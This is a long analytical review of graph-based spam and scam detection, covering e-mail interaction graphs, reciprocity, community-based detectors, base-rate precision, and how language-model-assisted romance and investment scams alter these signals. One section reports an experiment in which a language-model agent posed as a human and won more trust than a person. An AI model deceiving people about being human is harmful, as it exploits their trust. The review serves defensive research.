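Studies differ on whether the degree distribution of spam follows a power law. Gomes and colleagues found approximate power laws for both kinds of sender, with exponents of 1.50 for spam and 1.36 for legitimate mail. Boykin and Roychowdhury also found power laws for both. The Swedish researchers found a power law only for legitimate mail, with exponents of 2.7 and 2.3 in their two main recordings. Their spam graphs had bulges that a power law does not fit, especially in the number of addresses a sender wrote to.

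Moradi and colleagues suggest in their 2010 report that the earlier data were too local. One inbox or department receives only a few messages from each mailing, so a spammer with 5,000 recipients looks like one with two or three. They also point out that they classified each message, whereas the Brazilian study classified addresses as spammers or legitimate senders. An address that sent both kinds of message belongs to both classes in that study.

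The fitting methods probably matter too. Gomes and colleagues fitted a straight line by regression and reported that it explained 96.5% of the variation for spam. A line can do that and still miss a bulge like the one in their own plots, where spam senders were much more likely than legitimate ones to have between 1 and about 20 contacts. The 2012 Swedish study used maximum likelihood and separately tested how well the curve fits. Applying that procedure to the Brazilian logs would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method rather than the data.

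The Swedish evidence is stronger on the narrow question, because a backbone link carries far more of each mailing. Either way, the practical value for detection is limited. Gomes and colleagues call the degree distribution a weak discriminator, and found that incomplete data about outsiders raises the exponent for both kinds of mail. The bulge also shrinks as the log gets longer, because the combined graph moves closer to a power law. The Swedish team found that 12 hours of working-day traffic was enough to show the bulge, and then used it to look for individual spammers.

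### Path length and components

Gomes and colleagues could not separate spam from legitimate mail by average path length or by connected components, since every graph they built had short paths and a giant component. Moradi and colleagues, however, found longer paths in spam, averaging 8.5 steps against 7.0 for legitimate mail in their larger recording and 7.8 against 6.7 in the smaller one. The giant component held 73% of legitimate addresses and 54% of spam addresses in the larger recording, but the gap was small in the smaller one, at 84% and 79%.

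In the larger recording, the spam and legitimate graphs both had almost exactly one component for every ten addresses. The spam graph had more components in total (178,754, compared with 85,992) because it was about twice as large.

The day-by-day figures from the 2010 report are the best argument against relying on either path length or the giant component's share of addresses to detect spam. Legitimate mail usually had the shorter paths, but on the Sunday it averaged 13.7 steps against 12.4 for spam. The giant component's share changed even more. On the first day it held 30% of legitimate addresses and 50% of spam addresses, but on the second day the difference reversed, to 50% and 28%. Over the whole week it held 69% of legitimate addresses and 51% of spam addresses. The researchers add that calculating path lengths takes too much computation for very large networks.

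Taking the direction of messages into account gives a clearer result. The largest group in which every address could reach every other by following messages from sender to recipient held 3.3% of the legitimate addresses and 0.7% of the spam addresses. Such a group can form only where people reply to each other or pass messages around in a circle, so the difference again largely reflects missing replies.

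Gomes and colleagues could not use Boykin and Roychowdhury's component-based method on their server logs because every graph they built had a giant component. In a graph of everyone's mail, spam and legitimate correspondence share recipients, so the friends' component and the spam component are joined.

In the thirty-day Brazilian log, the difference between spam and legitimate mail also depends on which accounts are counted. Gomes and colleagues measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether accounts with many contacts tend to write to others with many contacts. Among insiders, the figure was 0.23 for legitimate mail and 0.05 for spam. When they included outsiders, the figures were nearly the same, at −0.13 and −0.14. They suspect that subscriptions to outside mailing lists lower the legitimate figure, because one sender with thousands of contacts writes to people with few.

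### Daily rhythm and bursts

People send less mail at night and at weekends, while bulk-mailing programs can run all the time. In the eight-day log in Gomes's thesis, the arrival rate of legitimate mail varied by a factor of five, while the rate of spam stayed about the same. Duan, Gopalan and Yuan's *Behavioral Characteristics of Spammers and Their Network Reachability Properties* found a similar pattern in 25 million messages that reached Florida State University over two months in 2005. Legitimate mail followed a clear weekly cycle, and the standard deviation of its daily volume was 40% of the mean, compared with 17% for spam.

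Spam can arrive in bursts even when its average rate is steady. *Correlations and Omori law in Spamming* (Pica Ciamarra, Coniglio and de Arcangelis, 2008) examined the junk folders of four academics in Naples. The largest held 160,000 messages and received one about every five minutes. Over weeks the total grew at a steady rate, with only small changes between day and night, but over minutes the messages came in bursts. Short gaps between messages tended to follow other short gaps, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the gaps.

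They attribute each burst to one spammer, who sends several messages to the same person through a botnet, a network of infected computers under one controller. The messages take different routes and arrive minutes apart. No recipient got two spam messages from the same internet address within a few hours, which fits this explanation. A simulation with ten messages per burst, which became less frequent over time as earthquake aftershocks do, reproduced the measured gaps. Gomes's thesis, by contrast, found gaps close to what independent arrivals would produce. The two results may well be compatible, since a university's border server mixes thousands of unrelated mailings, which would hide the bursts in any one of them.

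Gomes and colleagues compared the timing of spam and legitimate e-mail more formally. They divided time into slots of a few seconds and marked each slot 1 if any messages arrived and 0 if none did, so a short stretch of traffic became a string such as 01001. They chose the slot length so that half the slots would contain a message, which would make all strings of a given length equally common if messages arrived independently. Neither kind of traffic was that random, but legitimate e-mail was further from random than spam, with more long silences and isolated messages. The difference grew with the length of the string.

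The slot lengths also reflect the daily rhythm. During working hours, four-second slots suited both kinds of mail. Outside working hours, the researchers needed eleven-second slots for legitimate mail but only five-second slots for spam.

All these results describe the combined traffic of many senders. They could help a service notice a wave of spam, but they do not identify the sender, and a spammer can easily schedule messages for office hours.

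### Repeat contacts and even treatment

The timing of messages within a pair of correspondents is closer to what a detector needs. Gomes and colleagues measured it with the stack distance, the number of different pairs that appear in the log between two successive messages of the same pair. Suppose the log lists Ana–Ben, Ana–Carla, Dan–Eve, Ana–Carla and then Ben–Ana. Direction is ignored, so the first and last entries are the same pair. The stack distance between them is 2, because Ana–Carla counts only once and Dan–Eve is the only other pair in between.

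Stack distances were much shorter in legitimate mail, which means that people exchange several messages in a short time and then stop. Spam rarely repeats a pair of addresses quickly. Stack distance counts other traffic instead of minutes, so the same conversation has a longer distance on a busier server. Measuring it also requires at least two messages between the same two addresses, and spam addresses averaged only 1.63 messages in all, so many of them have no stack distance.

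Legitimate senders also divide their attention unevenly. They write often to a few people and rarely to others, while a spammer tends to send everyone the same number of messages. Gomes and colleagues measured evenness with normalised entropy. If $p(y)$ is the share of $x$'s messages that go to recipient $y$, and $O(x)$ is again the set of accounts that $x$ has written to, then

$$H(x) = \frac{-\sum_{y \in O(x)} p(y)\log p(y)}{\log |O(x)|}$$

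The entropy score is 1 when every recipient gets the same number of messages, and it approaches 0 when nearly all of them go to one person. A spammer who sends one message to each of four people scores 1. A user who sends seven messages to one colleague and one to each of three others scores 0.68. Spam senders had higher entropy than legitimate senders in the department's logs, and counting bytes instead of messages gave a similar result.

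This measure is also unreliable for addresses that sent few messages. Anyone who has sent one message to each of three people scores 1, including a new employee introducing themselves. An address with a single recipient has no score, because the denominator is zero. Most spam addresses sent very little, which may explain part of their evenness. The measure would be more convincing for senders with, say, twenty messages or more, where an even pattern is unlikely to arise by chance.

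### Growth of the graph and lifespan of senders

The changing addresses that lower a spammer's out-degree also make the spam graph grow quickly. In the department's logs there were 61 sender addresses for every 100 spam messages, against 28 for every 100 legitimate ones. But spam went to only 12,867 recipients, against 26,450 for legitimate mail, so the spam graph grew mainly by adding new senders. Neither graph's growth showed signs of levelling off during the six weeks, though Gomes and colleagues expected that the legitimate one's eventually might, since people have a limited number of correspondents.

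The Swedish week shows a similar but weaker difference. The daily and weekly graphs in the 2010 report imply that the average address appeared on about 1.6 of the seven days in the legitimate network and about 1.3 in the spam network. These averages include recipients as well as senders, which probably narrows the gap.

If spammers discard addresses quickly, a short lifespan might be a warning sign. The evidence here is about internet addresses, which identify machines, not e-mail addresses. Ramachandran and Feamster collected spam for 18 months at a domain with no real users. About 85% of the machines that contacted it sent it fewer than ten messages in that time. Of the machines they could link to one botnet, about three quarters were active only once, for less than two minutes. This supports the idea that spammers spread their work over many short-lived senders, although data from one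 domain doesn't show what those machines sent elsewhere.

Legitimate senders, however, often look just as short-lived. In the Florida data, Duan and colleagues found that 81% of the machines that sent only spam were active for no more than a day, as were 75% of those that sent only legitimate mail. Message counts were no more useful, since 93% of the spam-only machines and 91% of the legitimate-only ones sent ten or fewer messages in two months. Duan and colleagues conclude that the length of activity does not reliably distinguish the two. A machine's apparent lifespan mostly reflects how often it had reason to write to Florida State. A small company's mail server may have run for years and still have sent the university only one message that autumn.

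## How well do graph-based spam detectors work on real mail?

Graph-based detectors look almost perfect against simulated spammers but much weaker on real logs. The best result discussed here comes from a large provider's traffic, where a detector listed 100 suspects a day and the provider's content filter later caught about a third of them sending spam. That is about 80 times the rate expected from picking accounts at random. However, each list contained under 1% of the spammers the filter had yet to catch, and the detector needed the filter's results to produce the list.

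### Seven features and simulated spammers

The detector that Lam and Yeung published in 2007 describes each sender by seven numbers. Four of them measure volume: messages sent, messages received, accounts written to and accounts heard from. Reciprocity and the clustering coefficient are two more. The last compares how much each recipient writes back with how much the sender wrote. If $m(x,y)$ is the number of messages that $x$ sent to $y$, the write-back ratio is

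$$W(x) = \frac{1}{|O(x)|} \sum_{y \in O(x)} \frac{m(y,x)}{m(x,y)}$$

If Ana sends Ben ten messages and gets eight back, and sends Carla two and gets none, her average ratio across the two recipients is (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4. A spammer's ratio should be close to zero.

The detector rescales each number by subtracting the average over all senders and dividing by the variance. It then multiplies clustering by 15, the write-back ratio by 10 and the other five by 1, so that each sender becomes a point in a seven-dimensional space. Someone has to label a few senders as legitimate (+1) or as spammers (−1). The detector scores every other sender from its three nearest labelled neighbours, giving closer ones more weight:

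$$s(x) = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{j=1}^{3} e^{-d(x,j)^2 / 2\sigma^2} \, y_j$$

Here $d(x,j)$ is the distance to neighbour $j$, $y_j$ is that neighbour's label, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If the weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and only the most distant neighbour is a spammer, the score is (0.9 + 0.8 − 0.3)/3, or about 0.47, so the sender looks legitimate.

Lam and Yeung tested this on the Enron corpus, the mailboxes of 150 users at an American energy company, which a US regulator made public. They extracted 4,150 legitimate senders and added 5,000 invented spam accounts. Each invented account sent one message to each of its randomly chosen recipients, who each replied with a probability of 5%. About two thirds of the invented accounts had only one recipient, in line with the measurements from the Brazilian department. With 3% of senders labelled, the detector caught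 99% of the spammers and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the legitimate senders.

This result is weak evidence about real spam because Lam and Yeung built the social-ties hypothesis into their simulated spammers. The spammers wrote to random recipients, who rarely know each other, and their 5% reply rate kept reciprocity and the write-back ratio near zero. Lam and Yeung also chose the feature weights and the number of neighbours by trying different values on the same data. They doubted that the method was accurate enough to use alone and preferred to combine it with content filters. They noted that one false alarm on a busy sender affects many messages.

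### Senders with an unusual number of recipients

Moradi and colleagues tested a simpler idea on the Swedish backbone traffic, using the bulge that spam adds to the power law of legitimate mail. For each number of recipients $k$, their method compares the observed share of addresses with the share that the power law predicts. In the larger recording, the exponent for the number of recipients was 2.3:

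$$r(k) = \frac{n_{\text{observed}}(k)}{C k^{-2.3}}$$

Suppose the power law predicts 1,000 addresses with 12 recipients and the log contains 5,000, so that $r(12) = 5$. The method calculates how far such ratios typically are from their median, and flags every address whose ratio exceeds a set multiple of that distance. If $r(12)$ is over the limit, the method flags all 5,000 addresses, including the roughly 1,000 that the power law predicts, because it uses only the number of accounts each address wrote to.

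Before filtering, the flags did little to separate spam from legitimate mail. Spam made up 74.8% of the messages from flagged addresses, compared with 70% of all delivered messages in the larger recording. Many of the flagged addresses had sent only one message, which was as likely to be legitimate as spam. Others were mostly large legitimate senders such as mailing lists. When the researchers left out one-message senders and addresses with 100 or more recipients, the share of spam rose to 96.9%. With only one day of traffic, it reached 95.5%.

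The remaining addresses had sent only about a quarter of all the spam. The exclusions remove the throwaway addresses that spammers use once or twice, which send much of the spam. The researchers chose the exclusions after seeing where the errors fell. The percentages are shares of messages, so they do not show what share of the flagged addresses belonged to spammers.

In the smaller recording, only 87.3% of the flagged addresses' messages were spam after the same exclusions. Much of the difference between the two recordings comes from the traffic rather than the method, because only 39% of the smaller recording's messages were spam to begin with. The ratio of spam to legitimate mail among the flagged addresses' messages was about 13 times the overall ratio in the larger recording and 11 times the overall ratio in the smaller one.

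### Communities of spammers

Cohen and Hendler, in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, judge an account partly by the accounts around it. They analysed 26 days of outgoing mail logs from a large, unnamed provider in August 2010. The logs cover about 138 million messages, 4.6 million of the provider's own accounts and about 30 million outside addresses. They counted an account as a spammer if the provider's content filter had tagged at least one of its messages as spam, which gave 14,209 spammers.

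A community is a group of accounts with many edges among themselves and few to the rest. Cohen and Hendler divided each day's graph into communities and found 83% of the spammers in communities where more than 15% of the accounts were spammers, although spammers made up well under 1% of the provider's accounts. Spammers can share a community and still have low clustering, because clustering counts only triangles. Two spammers who write to the same ten strangers create twenty edges and no triangle, so each has a clustering coefficient of 0, but a community-finding program will still group them.

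Spammers end up in the same communities by accident, because of how they collect addresses:

- They write to each other. Programs that harvest or guess addresses also pick up other spammers' accounts. On average, 32% of the mail that spammers received came from other spammers, against 0.3% for legitimate accounts.
- They share victims. Cohen and Hendler cite research in which some botnets had more than 20% of their recipients in common.
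- They write to people who know each other. If someone harvests a company's staff addresses and splits the list among several bots, the employees' own correspondence connects those bots.

Some of the 83% may be less informative than it seems. Cohen and Hendler describe the share of spammers as a fraction of the provider's own accounts in the community, so a spammer who wrote only to outside addresses could be the only account counted, giving that community a share of 100%.

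#### How the detector works

When a chance link joined the spam and the friends in one person's inbox, Boykin and Roychowdhury planned to cut the edges that carried the most shortest paths, and they found only one such link in three years of one author's saved mail. A provider's graph has a great many such links, so Cohen and Hendler look for groups inside a connected network. Their detector processes one day of outgoing logs at a time:

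1. It builds the day's interaction graph and marks every account that sent a message tagged by the content filter that day.
2. It runs the Louvain algorithm, which starts with each account in its own group and merges groups as long as this raises modularity, a measure of how many more edges fall inside groups than chance would produce. The output is a hierarchy, with small communities nested in larger ones.
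3. It calculates the "spamminess" of every community at every level, and collects unmarked accounts from the worst communities until it has at least ten times as many as it needs for the final list.
4. It ranks those accounts with a classifier made of many decision trees. The classifier uses the numbers of messages sent and received and of different senders and recipients, counted once for the whole graph and once inside the community.

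If $spam(a,d)$ is the number of tagged messages that account $a$ sent on day $d$, the spamminess of community $C$ is

$$S_d(C) = \frac{|\{a \in C : spam(a,d) > 0\}|}{|C|}$$

If the filter has caught eight of a community's ten accounts, the community's spamminess is 0.8 and the other two accounts become suspects. The classifier trains on the day's marked spammers and an equal number of randomly chosen legitimate accounts, because otherwise it could do well by labeling every account legitimate.

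#### Results

To score each list, Cohen and Hendler counted a suspect as a success if the filter had tagged none of its messages up to that day but tagged at least one later in the logs. Over the first ten days, 34% of the top 100 suspects and 24% of the top 500 met this test, compared with 0.42% of all accounts the filter had not yet caught. The detector found the successful suspects an average of ten days before the filter did, and each sent about 200 messages in the meantime.

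The lists were short compared with the number of accounts to find. On an average day, about 5,200 active accounts had not yet been caught but would later send tagged spam. The top 500 contained about 120 of them, or 2.3%.

For four of the days, the researchers also had incoming logs, so they could run older detectors that require data on who wrote back. Lam and Yeung's method had a precision of 0.8% to 1.8% in its top 500, only two or three times better than chance. Four other published detectors scored 1% to 11%, while Cohen and Hendler's scored 23% to 31% using outgoing mail alone. One of the four, ErDOS, from an earlier project of Cohen's, used the same type of classifier on similar simple counts, but without communities. It scored 5% to 9%, so the communities probably account for most of the improvement.

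Lam and Yeung's method fell from 99% to under 2% partly because the two figures measure different things. The 99% is the share of all spammers caught. The later figure is the share of a suspect list that the filter subsequently caught, so spammers the filter had already found don't count as successes. The drop may also be partly because Cohen and Hendler ran their own versions of the rival methods, and because a short log gives recipients little time to reply. Even so, a gap this large suggests that real spammers are much harder to detect than simulated ones.

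### What a 1% false-alarm rate means for a million accounts

Lam and Yeung's simulation also had more spammers than legitimate senders, which makes high precision easy. If $b$ is the base rate, $t$ the share of abusive accounts that a detector catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\,b}{t\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose a provider has 1 million accounts, of which 0.42% are abusive, as in Cohen and Hendler's logs. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 3,780 of the 4,200 abusive accounts and 9,958 of the 995,800 innocent ones, so 27.5% of the 13,738 flagged accounts would be abusive.

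The table applies the formula to other cases. The last row covers business e-mail compromise. Brabec, Šrajer and colleagues, who run a detection system at the technology company Cisco, estimate in *A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (2023) that it accounts for between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 e-mails.

| Case | Base rate | Caught | False-alarm rate | Precision |
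|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and Yeung's test set | 55% | 99% | 0.5% | 99.6% |
| The same detector at the provider | 0.42% | 99% | 0.5% | 45.5% |
| The worked example | 0.42% | 90% | 1% | 27.5% |
| Business e-mail compromise, one message in 10,000 | 0.01% | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |

To reach 90% precision in the worked example while catching 90% of the abusive accounts, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 2,400 innocent accounts. For business e-mail compromise at the rate in the last row, it could wrongly flag only one in 100,000 legitimate messages.

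Cohen and Hendler's list of the 500 most suspicious accounts had about the same precision as the worked example, but contained about 120 abusive accounts, compared with 3,780 in the example. Precision fell as they lengthened the list, because the additional accounts came from communities with fewer known spammers.

### Detectors from 2023 to 2026

Newer systems mostly use the graph as one source of evidence among several. Cisco's system has more than 90 detectors, and a component called Mail Graph supplies some of them with the history of contact between sender and recipient. One detector flags senders who rarely write to the recipient, or to anyone at the recipient's company. Brabec and colleagues treat most such detections as weak signals on their own and combine them with a simple statistical model. Frequent past contact, however, is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. This fits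 the Brazilian finding that a reply is much more informative than the absence of one.

Guan, Stokes and colleagues (2024) trained *HetTree*, a graph neural network, to find compromised accounts, which attackers have taken over to send phishing, malware or spam. A graph neural network learns to describe each node by combining information from the nodes around it. The training data was a sample of 1.17 million senders and 4.7 million messages from a commercial e-mail platform. The graph contains much more than who wrote to whom, because its nodes include domains, internet addresses and messages as well as senders and recipients. The network also uses the known labels of other senders connected to the one it is classifying, much as Cohen and Hendler's detector relies on neighbours already caught.

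HetTree classified 98.48% of senders correctly, compared with 97.26% for the best competing method. Guan and colleagues do not say what share of the senders were compromised, so the accuracy is hard to interpret. The detector in the worked example is 98.96% accurate even though nearly three quarters of its flags are wrong, and flagging nobody in that example would be 99.58% accurate. But if half the senders in the HetTree sample were compromised, 98.48% would be excellent.

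*EvoMail* (2025) also uses a graph, but its edges join e-mails that share a domain or sender, arrive close together or have similar wording, so it is closer to a similarity network than to an interaction graph. A plain graph neural network on these data reached an F1 score of 87.3%, compared with 86.9% for the text model BERT and 89.6% for the full system, which adds a language model and a memory of past mistakes. Most of the test mail came from old public collections, and the rest was synthetic. When the synthetic attacks progressed from templates to AI-generated phishing, the plain graph model lost almost as much performance as BERT.

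#### Enron again, with invented attackers

*Filter-then-Verify* (Khadka, Koirala and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent of these detectors and tests the interaction graph more directly, on the same Enron corpus that Lam and Yeung used. It takes a network of 6,599 addresses and adds five invented campaigns, including a fake executive, a slow approach lasting a year and a hijacked employee account. The graph stage scores each sender and recipient on three things: whether the sender is writing more than usual, whether the two have a history and similar positions in the network, and how many of the sender's recipients that day belong to the same community.

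The graph stage alone flagged 425 interactions, including 49 of the 57 attacks (86%), for a precision of 11.5%. The score for unusual relationships was the most sensitive of the three scores, but its precision alone was only 2.3%, since people often have good reason to write to someone new. A text model then examined the flagged messages and cut the false alarms from 376 to 7, while the share of attacks caught fell to 82.4%. The paper reports a final precision of 92.2%, but 7 false alarms and about 47 caught attacks give 87%. The text model alone, run on all the mail, caught only 63% of the attacks.

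This is good evidence that the graph and the text can complement each other, but much weaker evidence about real attackers. Khadka and colleagues argue that the age of the Enron data matters little because patterns of trust are stable over time, and they support this by training on 1999–2000 and testing on 2001–2002. But they tested with the same invented campaigns, moved forward by 731 days, so only the office mail changed between the two periods.

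The study also shows a problem with detectors that keep updating their baseline for normal behaviour. An older method, which compares an address's current contacts with its recent ones, gave a high score of 10 on the first day of a campaign but only 2 by the fifth, because the attack had become part of the baseline. For the hijacked account, the score fell from 30 to 1.3 overnight.

### When the content filter writes the answer key

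Cohen and Hendler took their spam labels from a content filter, as the Swedish and Brazilian studies did. The most serious weakness of the evidence from real logs is therefore that well-written spam is mislabelled as legitimate mail, and this matters more as generated text improves.

Cohen and Hendler's detector depends on the content filter to mark the spammers that make a community suspicious, supply the classifier's training examples, and later determine which suspects were spammers. If language models wrote spam so well that the filter tagged none of it, every community would have a spamminess of 0, the classifier would have no examples of spammers to train on, and no suspect could be confirmed. The detector can therefore only supplement a content filter that still catches some spam.

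A filter that misses only some spammers still distorts a detector's measured precision. Suppose a detector lists 100 accounts, of which 60 are spammers. If the filter eventually catches half of those 60, the measured precision is 30%. If better-written spam cuts the share caught to a tenth, the measured precision is 6%, though the list is just as accurate. Cohen and Hendler had this problem at the end of their logs, where the remaining suspects were either spammers who always got past the filter or innocent accounts, and they could not tell which.

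They call 34% a lower bound for this reason, and they are probably right, but some errors can inflate the figure. An account counts as a spammer after one tagged message, so an innocent account that sends a thousand messages a month has many chances to be mislabeled, and its volume may also lead the detector to flag it.

Labeling errors affect the Swedish method less, because it does not use labels to pick out individual addresses. But the researchers fitted its power-law curve to the mail that SpamAssassin had classified as legitimate, so spam that passed the filter would distort the curve that the method treats as normal.

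*Improving Spam Detection Based on Structural Similarity*, an early Brazilian study, groups senders whose recipients overlap. It then uses past classifications by SpamAssassin, a spam filter, to decide which groups are spammers, because the grouping alone cannot distinguish spam from legitimate mail. Three people read 879 messages that SpamAssassin had classified as spam and the graph method had classified as legitimate. They judged about 60% to be legitimate and about 40% to be spam, so the graph method was right more often on these messages.

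These 879 messages were only 0.24% of the mail and by definition the disputed cases, so the figures do not give SpamAssassin's overall error rate. The researchers kept the full text only of messages that SpamAssassin tagged as spam, so they could not check the messages it let through, which is where well-written spam would be.

### Labels from other sources

User reports are the obvious substitute, since a recipient knows whether a message was welcome. Cisco's customers send back messages that the system wrongly blocked or missed. Brabec and colleagues call these reports precious but find them noisy and unevenly distributed, with some customers reporting far more than others. Reports probably also share some of the filter's weakness, because a recipient who believes a fraudulent message has no reason to report it, at least until they have lost money.

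Members of the Cisco team take turns labelling a random sample of the messages that the system flagged, which gives an unbiased estimate of precision, the share of flags that are right. Finding the attacks that the system missed would mean reading huge numbers of ordinary messages, most of which the team is not allowed to see. Brabec and colleagues say that recall, the share of attacks that the system catches, is impossible to measure in practice. Instead, they hold precision steady and try to raise the share of mail that the system flags.

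Human reviewers also have trouble with well-written openings. Brabec and colleagues give the example of a short message in which the sender asks when the recipient is free and mentions something to get done. Nobody can judge it from the text alone, so a reviewer would have to check whether the sender and recipient had written to each other before. But labels based on contact history cannot independently test a detector that uses the same history.

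Trap addresses avoid both problems. Project Honey Pot posts addresses that belong to nobody on websites, then records which programs collect them and who later writes to them. Any message to such an address is unsolicited, no matter how well written it is. In *Revealing Social Networks of Spammers Through Spectral Clustering*, Xu, Kliger and colleagues (2013) used these records to find communities of address harvesters that behaved alike, which supports Cohen and Hendler's view that harvesting ties spammers together. However, traps identify only senders who use harvested or guessed addresses, and they provide no examples of legitimate mail. They would miss an operator whose language model researches each target before writing, unless the trap address came with a convincing fake identity.

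## Does a scam run by a language model still look like spam in the graph?

A scam run by a language model looks only partly like spam in the graph. Older spam stood out mainly because almost nobody answered it, but a conversational scam needs replies. Language models make it easy to hold thousands of conversations at once, so reciprocity and timing lose much of their value as signals. Low clustering is still a signal, because strangers picked from a list don't know each other, but legitimate salespeople show the same pattern. The most reliable signal is whom an account contacts, especially if known scammers have contacted the same people. None of the studies below measured the graph of a real scam run by a language model. The evidence comes from older fake accounts, one small experiment and companies' reports on operations they shut down.

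### From cold messages to long conversations

In romance-baiting, a scammer spends weeks building a friendship or romance by text, then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations, most of them trafficking survivors from compounds in Southeast Asia. Workers send mass messages, such as texts that seem meant for someone else, and ask whoever replies about their job, family and investments. They drop people who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply. Once one of the remaining targets trusts the worker, a senior colleague takes over and extracts the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked only on the stages before that handover.

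All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT daily to translate, polish or draft replies. A minority described trials in which one worker used a model to chat with several victims at once. Nobody reported a model running the trust-building stage alone, because coerced workers still cost less than the model.

In 2025 Meta and OpenAI disrupted a Cambodian scam centre that ran its scam across several services. According to Meta (2025), the scammers used ChatGPT to write a text message containing a link to a WhatsApp chat. They soon moved targets to Telegram and asked them to like TikTok videos. After telling targets how much they had supposedly earned, they asked for a cryptocurrency deposit as the next task. According to Digital Watch's *WhatsApp scams prompt Meta crackdown*, the messages were in English, Spanish and Swahili. Anyone who followed the link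 probably sent the first WhatsApp message, so in WhatsApp's graph the scammer would look like a business that people contact.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a more automated Cambodian operation, "Date Bait". Social media ads for a fake dating agency led Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent them to Telegram, where automated replies and workers using ChatGPT continued the conversation. The receptionist then passed each man to a "mentor", who demanded larger and larger payments. The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, though OpenAI could not verify this.

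OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes another network, probably based around the Cambodian city of Poipet, which OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Its members used ChatGPT to write and translate conversations on WhatsApp and Telegram. They ran investment, romance and gambling scams and also posed as police officers demanding fines. This network, too, may have dealt with hundreds of targets. That figure presumably leaves out people who ignored the first message, whose failure to reply made older spam easy to recognise.

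### A week of chatting with a model

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could build trust on its own. They recruited 36 volunteers, mostly from a university community. Four took part only in a pilot and ten withdrew, which left 22. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners, a person and a language-model agent, and believed both were people. The researchers asked volunteers to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. Both partners followed a week-long plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic.

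Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote most of the agent's messages, and GPT-4o summarised each day's chat for the agent to refer back to. Other software split long replies into bursts, added typos and waited up to several minutes before answering. The agent went offline overnight and sometimes restarted a conversation that had gone quiet. The human partners, who had six hours of training, chatted as part of their normal jobs.

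The volunteers trusted the model more than the person (p = 0.007 on the combined score). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and connection, and was not statistically significant for reliability. The volunteers also sent the model 70–80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the model, compared with 18% for the person.

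With 22 volunteers, that is a difference of about six people. Chance would produce such a gap about 3% of the time if nobody complied only with the human partner, and 7% of the time if one person did. The two requests also differed, since the person recommended a puzzle app and the model recommended a productivity app it had already mentioned on the fifth day. Real scammers have far more practice than the human partners had, so the comparison may overstate how well the model would do against them. But both models are now well behind the best available.

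In an interaction graph, both partners would have perfect reciprocity because every volunteer wrote back to both. Counting messages would make the model look like the closer friend. But the volunteers had agreed to chat, and both partners introduced themselves as part of the study. Reciprocity depends on how many strangers would answer a cold message from a model, which the experiment doesn't show.

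In the same study, message text was little help in detecting romance-baiting. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and ran three moderation tools on them. Every flag on these conversations was a false alarm about a harmless remark. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 97.6% of generated tax scams but only 2% of the romance-baiting, which contains nothing objectionable until someone asks for money.

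### The same 100,000 strangers, four ways

In this invented example, a scam operation writes to 100,000 strangers over ten days, either from one account or from 2,000 accounts that each write to 50 people. Either 5% or 40% reply. None of the strangers are in contact with each other, each hears from only one account, and the service has a complete log.

| Measure, per account | One account, 5% reply | One account, 40% reply | 2,000 accounts, 5% reply | 2,000 accounts, 40% reply |
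|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-degree | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50 | 50 |
| New people contacted per day | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Average reciprocity | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average conversations | 5,000 | 40,000 | 2.5 | 20 |

Splitting the work across accounts changes out-degree and the pace of contact, and better conversation changes reciprocity, but neither affects clustering. Splitting also makes each account's reciprocity vary more by chance. At a 5% reply rate, about 150 of the 2,000 accounts would get no replies, while some would get five or six. At a 40% reply rate, most accounts would have a reciprocity between 0.26 and 0.54.

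### Out-degree

Out-degree was already a weak signal of spam in old e-mail, and spammers have never needed a language model to split a mailing over many accounts. The model instead reduces the work of dealing with replies.

Suppose that each conversation takes 15 minutes a day, the experiment's minimum. The 5,000 conversations in the example would then take 1,250 hours a day, or about 104 people working twelve-hour shifts. At 40%, the operation would need 833 people. Cold outreach on this scale used to require either a large staff or a scam that needed little conversation. With a language model it requires neither, though somebody still has to supply the accounts.

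Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that bosses bought phone numbers and identities in bulk, and that a dating or social media profile often cost $70–100 to set up. At that price, 2,000 accounts would cost $140,000–200,000. This is a real expense, but scam centres evidently already absorb the loss of many accounts. Meta banned more than 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025, and says it removed accounts before the centres could use them.

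A service cannot use out-degree, or any other measure of an account's contacts, to ban the account before it has contacted anyone. *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks* (2023) calls this an "early detection paradox". The usual detectors need an account's friendships or shared content, which the service wants to prevent fake accounts from creating.

### Reciprocity

Reciprocity separated spam from legitimate e-mail so well because spam gave recipients little reason to write back. Most spammers wanted a click or a purchase. But a text that seems to have reached the wrong number invites a polite correction, which counts as a reply.

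Scammers were getting better responses before language models could hold a conversation. *Friend or Faux* (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020) cites an earlier study of the Chinese social network Renren, where people accepted 20% of friend requests from fake accounts and 80% of those from real ones. On Facebook the difference was much smaller, and many fake accounts rarely or never had a request rejected. Ranking new Facebook accounts by rejection rate generally gave an AUC below 0.7. The AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random fake account as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These results may not carry over to messages, because answering a stranger takes more effort than the one click needed to accept a friend request.

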